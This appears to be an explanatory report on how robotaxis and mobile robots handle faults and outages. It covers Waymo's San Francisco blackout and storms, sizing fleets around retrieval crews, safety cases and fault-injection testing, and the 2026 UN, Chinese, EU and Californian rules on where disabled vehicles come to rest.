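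An alert is useful only if the operator has already decided how to respond to it. For example, the operator could stop new trips once the wait for an assistant passes one minute and start parking empty cars at two minutes. Cars with passengers should finish their trips if they can, because stopping early could leave people on dark streets.

Sending every car home at once can make the surge worse. If 800 cars each cross ten dark signals on the way back and request confirmation at one signal in 20, they make 400 extra requests. If the cars set off over 10 minutes, they add 40 requests a minute, more than all 30 assistants can clear. Spreading the departures over 40 minutes reduces that to 10 a minute. During the blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them in waves. That is the right order as long as the cars can find somewhere to park.

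Parked cars also need enough charge to leave later. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. They blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. If a stationary car's equipment draws 2 kilowatts, 6 kilowatt-hours of remaining charge last three hours. The operator should recall the cars with the least charge first and have parked cars switch off whatever they don't need. The operator also needs a depot that still has power.

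When operators can foresee a hazard, they can withdraw the fleet before it arrives. On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet as a storm arrived and paused the service around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then one car was blocking a flooded intersection and another had broken down. Five days later, Waymo stopped the service at 4 am, before the next storm, to help keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)).

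The earlier withdrawal is an improvement, but it won't help with a substation fire or a software failure, which happen without warning. It also removes transport when some people may need it most, such as before an evacuation. If many residents of a city had given up their own cars, they could be stranded at home. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for mass dependence on automated vehicles.

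### Staff, crews and the size of the fleet

Hiring extra assistants is the most obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. To keep up with 45 requests a minute, the company in the example would need 45 assistants instead of 30, and the extra 15 would have little to do on most days. It could instead train other employees to help in a surge or borrow assistants from other cities. Borrowing works for a local power cut but not for a failure of the company's central system, which may stop cars in every city at once.

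Waymo declined to tell the San Francisco hearing how many cars it has per remote operator or when it would have more capacity. If a third of its 3,000 or so cars had asked for help at once in early 2026, each of the 70 assistants on duty would have had about 14 requests. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), and now has more than 4,000, according to GSMinfo. Staffing that was adequate for the smaller fleet may not be enough now if the cars still need as much help.

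The line for police and firefighters should have its own staff. If the same people also handle routine requests, a surge in those requests delays the most urgent calls.

Remote assistants cannot help a car that will not move, so a city also has to consider how many cars the company's crews can collect. It could tie the size of the fleet to that number:

largest fleet = cars that crews can retrieve within the time limit ÷ share of cars that need retrieval

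Suppose a company has 15 crews, each crew takes 30 minutes per car, and the city wants every stopped car off the road within two hours. The crews can retrieve 60 cars in that time. During the blackout, at least 63 of 829 cars (about 7.6%) needed retrieval, assuming no car needed it twice. At that rate, the city could allow about 790 cars. But the crews have to drive through the gridlock too, and if each retrieval takes an hour, the limit falls to about 395.

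The limit depends most on how many cars can get themselves off the road. The same 15 crews could support a fleet of only 60 if a lost connection left every car unable to move, but 3,000 if the company could show that just 2% would need retrieval. The limit would therefore give the company a commercial reason to improve the cars' own fallback, which would do more good than hiring crews.

Waymo says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a fixed limit that replaces robotaxi trips with ordinary car trips could cause more injuries than it prevents. A city could reduce this risk by limiting how many robotaxis may be in one district at a time, and lowering that limit when a storm or a large event is likely to slow the crews down. San Francisco already keeps robotaxis away from some large events, according to GSMinfo. The district limit would also address clusters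 like those at Fisherman's Wharf and Alamo Square, where six or seven cars were enough to close a road.

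## Testing and approving fallback behaviour

If a city ties the size of a fleet to the share of cars that need retrieval in a blackout, it has to know that share before the next one. An assessor needs a reason to believe a company's promise that the share will be, say, 2%, or that a car will reach a refuge after losing a sensor or stay still when somebody may be underneath it.

### Claims that a test could disprove

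Regulators increasingly ask for these reasons as a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The company makes claims about the vehicle, supplies evidence such as test results, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. The assessor looks for gaps in that explanation.

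"The car responds safely to faults" is too vague to check. A better claim specifies the fault, the place and the result. For example, a company might claim that if a car loses its right-facing sensor in the left-hand lane of an English motorway without a hard shoulder, it can drive 800 metres to an emergency area and stop there, with fewer than one crash in 190 attempts. One in 190 is the break-even rate from the earlier comparison with waiting for a traffic officer.

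| What has to be true | Evidence to ask for | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the failure | Runs in which engineers disconnect, cover or misalign the sensor | A misaligned sensor that the software treats as healthy |
| The other sensors cover the route | Measurements of what the car detects in each direction, at night and in spray | A stationary vehicle that the car detects too late to stop |
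| The car crashes less than once in 190 drives | About 570 varied runs without a crash | Several crashes, or runs that all took place on a dry, empty track |
| The emergency area has room | Records of how often each area is full | A full area, with the next one 1.2 kilometres further on |
| Waiting in the lane would do more harm | Records of how long help takes | Officers who usually arrive much sooner than the assumed 8 minutes 38 seconds |

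A car that crashes on average once in 190 runs has only about a 5% chance of completing 570 without a crash, so 570 clean runs are fairly strong evidence that the car's crash rate is below that limit. If the car crashes once during testing, the company needs about 900 runs to support the same claim. The limit of one in 190 may be too generous. If crashes on the way were as severe as collisions with stopped cars, the limit would tighten to about one in 460, and the company would need about 1,400 clean runs.

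A safety case is weak mainly because the company chooses its claims. The company can support every claim and still leave out a hazard, such as a robot stopping on a level crossing. An assessor can guard against this by starting from the hazard analysis and checking which claim covers each harmful stop.

### Injecting faults

Testers cause failures deliberately rather than wait for parts to fail. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024) lists tests of the basic stopping manoeuvre and of a person taking over from it. An assessor also needs to know what happens when a fault occurs at a bad moment.

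A fallback has roughly six phases: detecting the fault, choosing a response, changing lanes, slowing down, standing still and moving off again. Testing each phase with eight kinds of fault in the four places from the earlier decision table takes 192 tests. Adding a second, different fault during each phase takes another 1,344. These counts don't include variations in weather or traffic.

Nobody will run all of these cases on a track, so the company can simulate them and the assessor can then repeat 30 of them, chosen at random, with a real car. If the simulation gives the wrong result in one case out of ten, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one error. The assessor should also repeat the cases that look worst, such as a lane change in which the sensor facing the new lane fails halfway across.

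Before each test run, the company should write down where the car should stop. If it decides what counts as success after seeing the result, it can always pass a car that stopped in the middle lane. The right stopping place depends on the fault and the surroundings. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may have to stop at once.

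The same approach works for other machines. Testers can send a drone a false "landed" signal while it hovers above a net, or put a legged robot in a safety harness and cut its power mid-stride on a staircase.

### Cutting the data link

A complete loss of connection is the easiest link failure to test and probably the easiest for the software to recognise. A connection that keeps dropping and returning is harder. Testers should also delay a remote assistant's answer by 40 seconds, so that it arrives after a pedestrian has stepped in front of the car, and check that the car rejects it. If the company allows remote driving, testers should cut the link while the car is halfway across a lane.

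Another test run should keep the link working but have nobody available to answer. A company that tests only broken connections would miss the kind of queue that built up in San Francisco.

### Exercises with people

Fire and police crews should take part in the tests without a briefing on the car, since they will not get one on a real call. One crew might have to get a car moved from a fire station exit. In a harder exercise, an officer orders a car to clear the lane while a dummy lies underneath it. The car passes only if it stays where it is and tells the officer why.

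The company's phone line needs testing too, preferably without warning and on a busy evening. SFCTA reports that Waymo gave its emergency hotline dispatchers more training after the blackout. City supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to help develop shared communication protocols and emergency plans, in a project with the transportation authority of nearby Contra Costa County. Training and protocols help, but the assessor should still measure how long a firefighter waits between first noticing the car and seeing it move.

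A company can rehearse a fleet-wide stop by replaying a normal day's requests at three times the usual rate to the assistants on duty, while city dispatchers phone in about blocked ambulances. The rehearsal should also assume that the company's depot has no power. Engineers can then disconnect 20 real cars from the central system at once on a closed site and watch whether they park or all head for the same space.

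If 150 cars suffered unrelated faults and none needed retrieval, the result would support a claim that fewer than 2% of cars with such faults need it. But 150 cars running the same software in the same simulated outage are closer to one trial than to 150. To learn much more, the company would have to vary the outage, the district and the time of day.

### Measures that reveal harmful stopping

Once cars are in service, the assessor can replace some of these estimates with records. Each measure below shows a different part of the harm, and a company can improve any one of them by making something else worse.

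| Measure | What it shows | How a better figure could hide more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Time in a live lane | Exposure to collisions | Cars pull over sooner after a crash, before anyone has checked underneath |
| Place of rest | Whether the car got as far as it should have | Cars drive further with damaged sensors |
| Time until a person responds | Whether there are enough staff | Assistants approve requests after a glance |
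| People obstructed | Harm to others on the street | Cars wait on the pavement, where they delay fewer drivers but block wheelchair users |
| Number of stops | How often the software gives up | The software accepts more danger before it stops |
| Number of retrievals | How often a car needs a crew | Staff leave cars in the road for longer in the hope that they recover |

Averages can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose a fleet has 100 lane stops a month, averaging 20 minutes each. A software change then adds 900 stops of one minute each. The average falls to 2.9 minutes, but total stopped time in live lanes rises from 2,000 minutes to 2,900. The assessor should ask for that total per million miles, the longest stops and the worst hour of the year, and should count a blocked ambulance separately from delayed commuters.

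To fill the gap, the assessor needs records of stops as well as reports of technical failures. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles supports replacing reports of every disengagement during testing with reports of system failures that made a test driver take over. This change removes a lot of routine noise, but failure reports leave out cars that block a road while every part of them works, as many did during the San Francisco blackout.

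Near misses could provide an earlier warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises papers on vehicle regulation, the European Commission tested two measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The danger to a car stopped in a lane mostly comes from behind, so an operator should apply such measures to approaching drivers and count how many brake hard or swerve.

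### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content. They differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU countries, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

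Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late January 2027 unless the timetable changes. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

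Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts depend more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The company must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must also describe how the system responds to failures, for example through fallback, redundancy or switching off some functions, and record the limits of its simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

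The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported the template but objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard. That is a real problem in the US, where companies certify their own vehicles against objective tests. For fallback, though, a short list of fixed tests would be worse, because a company could tune its cars to pass them and neglect the many other combinations of fault and place. A safety case with tests that the assessor chooses seems a better compromise.

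### When the UN rules require fallback

The rules distinguish automated driving features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over when asked, from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, a car with the first kind of feature must go to a mitigated risk condition (MRC) if no fallback user is available or the user does not respond.

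A handover can also come too late to be safe. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed requiring an MRC whenever there isn't enough time for a handover, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A British paper from the same meetings lists other reasons for an MRC, including collisions, faults, leaving the operating limits and a remote command that disables the system.

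GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of the text. The new term partly addresses Koopman's objection to "minimal", but it does not specify how much risk remains or for whom.

The draft template, as quoted by the Alliance, had the car "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. The Alliance objected that police or firefighters may be far away. The rule would have been right for the Cruise car in San Francisco, but it could leave a car that has only clipped a mirror waiting in a live motorway lane.

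The drafters were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote, and many published summaries describe the January draft. An assessor should therefore check every provision against the final text.

### Where the car is allowed to stop

The rules set out when a car must reach an MRC, but not how or where. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The examples given of acceptable end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

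This flexibility is reasonable, because a car with no steering cannot reach a parking spot. But the reporting rules have gaps. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper for the drafting group, notes that companies must report a failure to reach an MRC when one is necessary, but not an MRC reached in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. The regulation does not define an unsafe place.

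A car that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road for two hours might therefore count as a success. If another vehicle hit it and injured somebody, the company would probably have to report the crash in a different category. If the car only delayed an ambulance or made a hundred drivers swerve, the regulator might never hear about the stop.

In July the group revised its guidance on failed MRCs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new text adds a situation in which the car does not reach a safe state in the way the company's safety case describes, and drops the wording about the chosen stopping place. The group postponed the question of collisions that the stopping place may have contributed to until its next phase.

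The wording of the safety case matters to an assessor because it determines which stops count as failures. If the company writes only that the car "will stop", a stop on a level crossing follows the plan. If it writes that the car will leave the crossing whenever its steering and motor still work, stopping there with both working is a failure that the company should report. Before approving the car, the assessor should insist that the company name where it will come to rest for every fault and type of road.

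The guidance is unfinished, though the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). SAE has argued that every car leaving its operating limits should aim for a safe and lawful stopping place, whether or not it has a fallback user (GlobalAutoRegs). The group instead removed an explanation of how cars with and without a fallback user might differ, because it had not fully explored the question (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

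In September, Canada proposed requiring the system to select an MRC as well as try to reach it. This small change of wording would give assessors a decision to examine. The UK has pointed out that the rules lack provisions for switching the system back on after a fault clears, and that some requirements have no matching assessment. It has also suggested new requirements for when remote support fails to arrive, and the European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet. The next working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so companies and assessors will have to deal with these gaps themselves for some time.

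### National and European rules

China has been more specific about where a car should stop. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside (GlobalAutoRegs). This requirement is close to Smith's idea of an expected condition, and an assessor could fail a car that stops in its lane without a good reason.

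The United States has no equivalent federal rule. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that belong to the agreement behind the UN template are expected to start adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, behaviour after a crash and dealings with emergency crews.

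| Rules | What they require when stopping may be unsafe | What they leave to the maker or operator |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and the global template | A fallback to an MRC, and a safety case that covers failures | The route and the resting place |
| EU rules on automated valet parking | No negative effect on safety or traffic flow, and an MRC after misuse or damage | The resting place, subject to the authority's pass marks |
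| China's GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 | An attempt to reach the roadside, unless a severe failure makes that unsafe | The judgement of when the roadside is unsafe |
| California's AB 1777 | Communication with emergency crews, and compliance with emergency-zone orders | How a disabled car gets out of the way |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An emergency stop that creates no additional hazards | The choice of any protective movement |

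### The EU's valet-parking tests

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles in a predefined area, trips on fixed routes and automated parking (EUR-Lex), but limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

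Such a car must go straight to an MRC when it detects misuse or damage to itself. If it only seems to have left its operating limits because of a positioning error, it can carry on once it has confirmed where it is, which is a sensible protection against false stops.

The tests include several of the failures an assessor would want to see tested. Testers cover one sensor, disconnect another, disable a system in the car and cause a critical fault in the car park's equipment. They also interrupt the wireless signal and, if necessary, wait until the car treats the loss as permanent. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand more scenarios.

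The approval authority should use its power to test stops on ramps. A car that halts on the only exit ramp during a fire could trap everyone behind it. The regulation lets the car leave this minimal risk condition once somebody switches it to manual mode and drives it, but the owner may be across town. The authority could require the car to clear the ramp before stopping if it still can, and require the car park to have staff who can move it otherwise.

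### California's duties to emergency crews

California's AB 1777 covers how driverless cars and first responders interact at emergency sites, according to SFCTA. Since July 2026 the law has required a staffed phone line for emergency services and a two-way voice link in each driverless car. When officials send an order for a geofence, an electronic boundary around an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

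The two minutes apply to the company's instruction, but a car may take far longer to carry it out. An assessor should time the exercise until the last car has left the area. The exercise should include a car that has lost its connection and never receives the order, and one that has to stay because somebody may be underneath it. Emergency crews need to know about any such car so they can plan another route or move it by hand.

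### Mobile robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

Pavement delivery robots and walking robots in factories fall outside the rules for cars. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will cover them from January 2027. It allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements. It also allows a remote supervisor to stop or start an autonomous mobile machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movements and surroundings, directly or through cameras.

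That condition prevents anyone from driving a robot blindly into a pedestrian. It also means a delivery robot whose cameras fail on a tram track has to get clear by itself or wait for a person to push it. The regulation lets the maker decide how, so the assessor should ask to see both the robot leaving the track with its cameras disconnected and a passer-by moving it with the power off.
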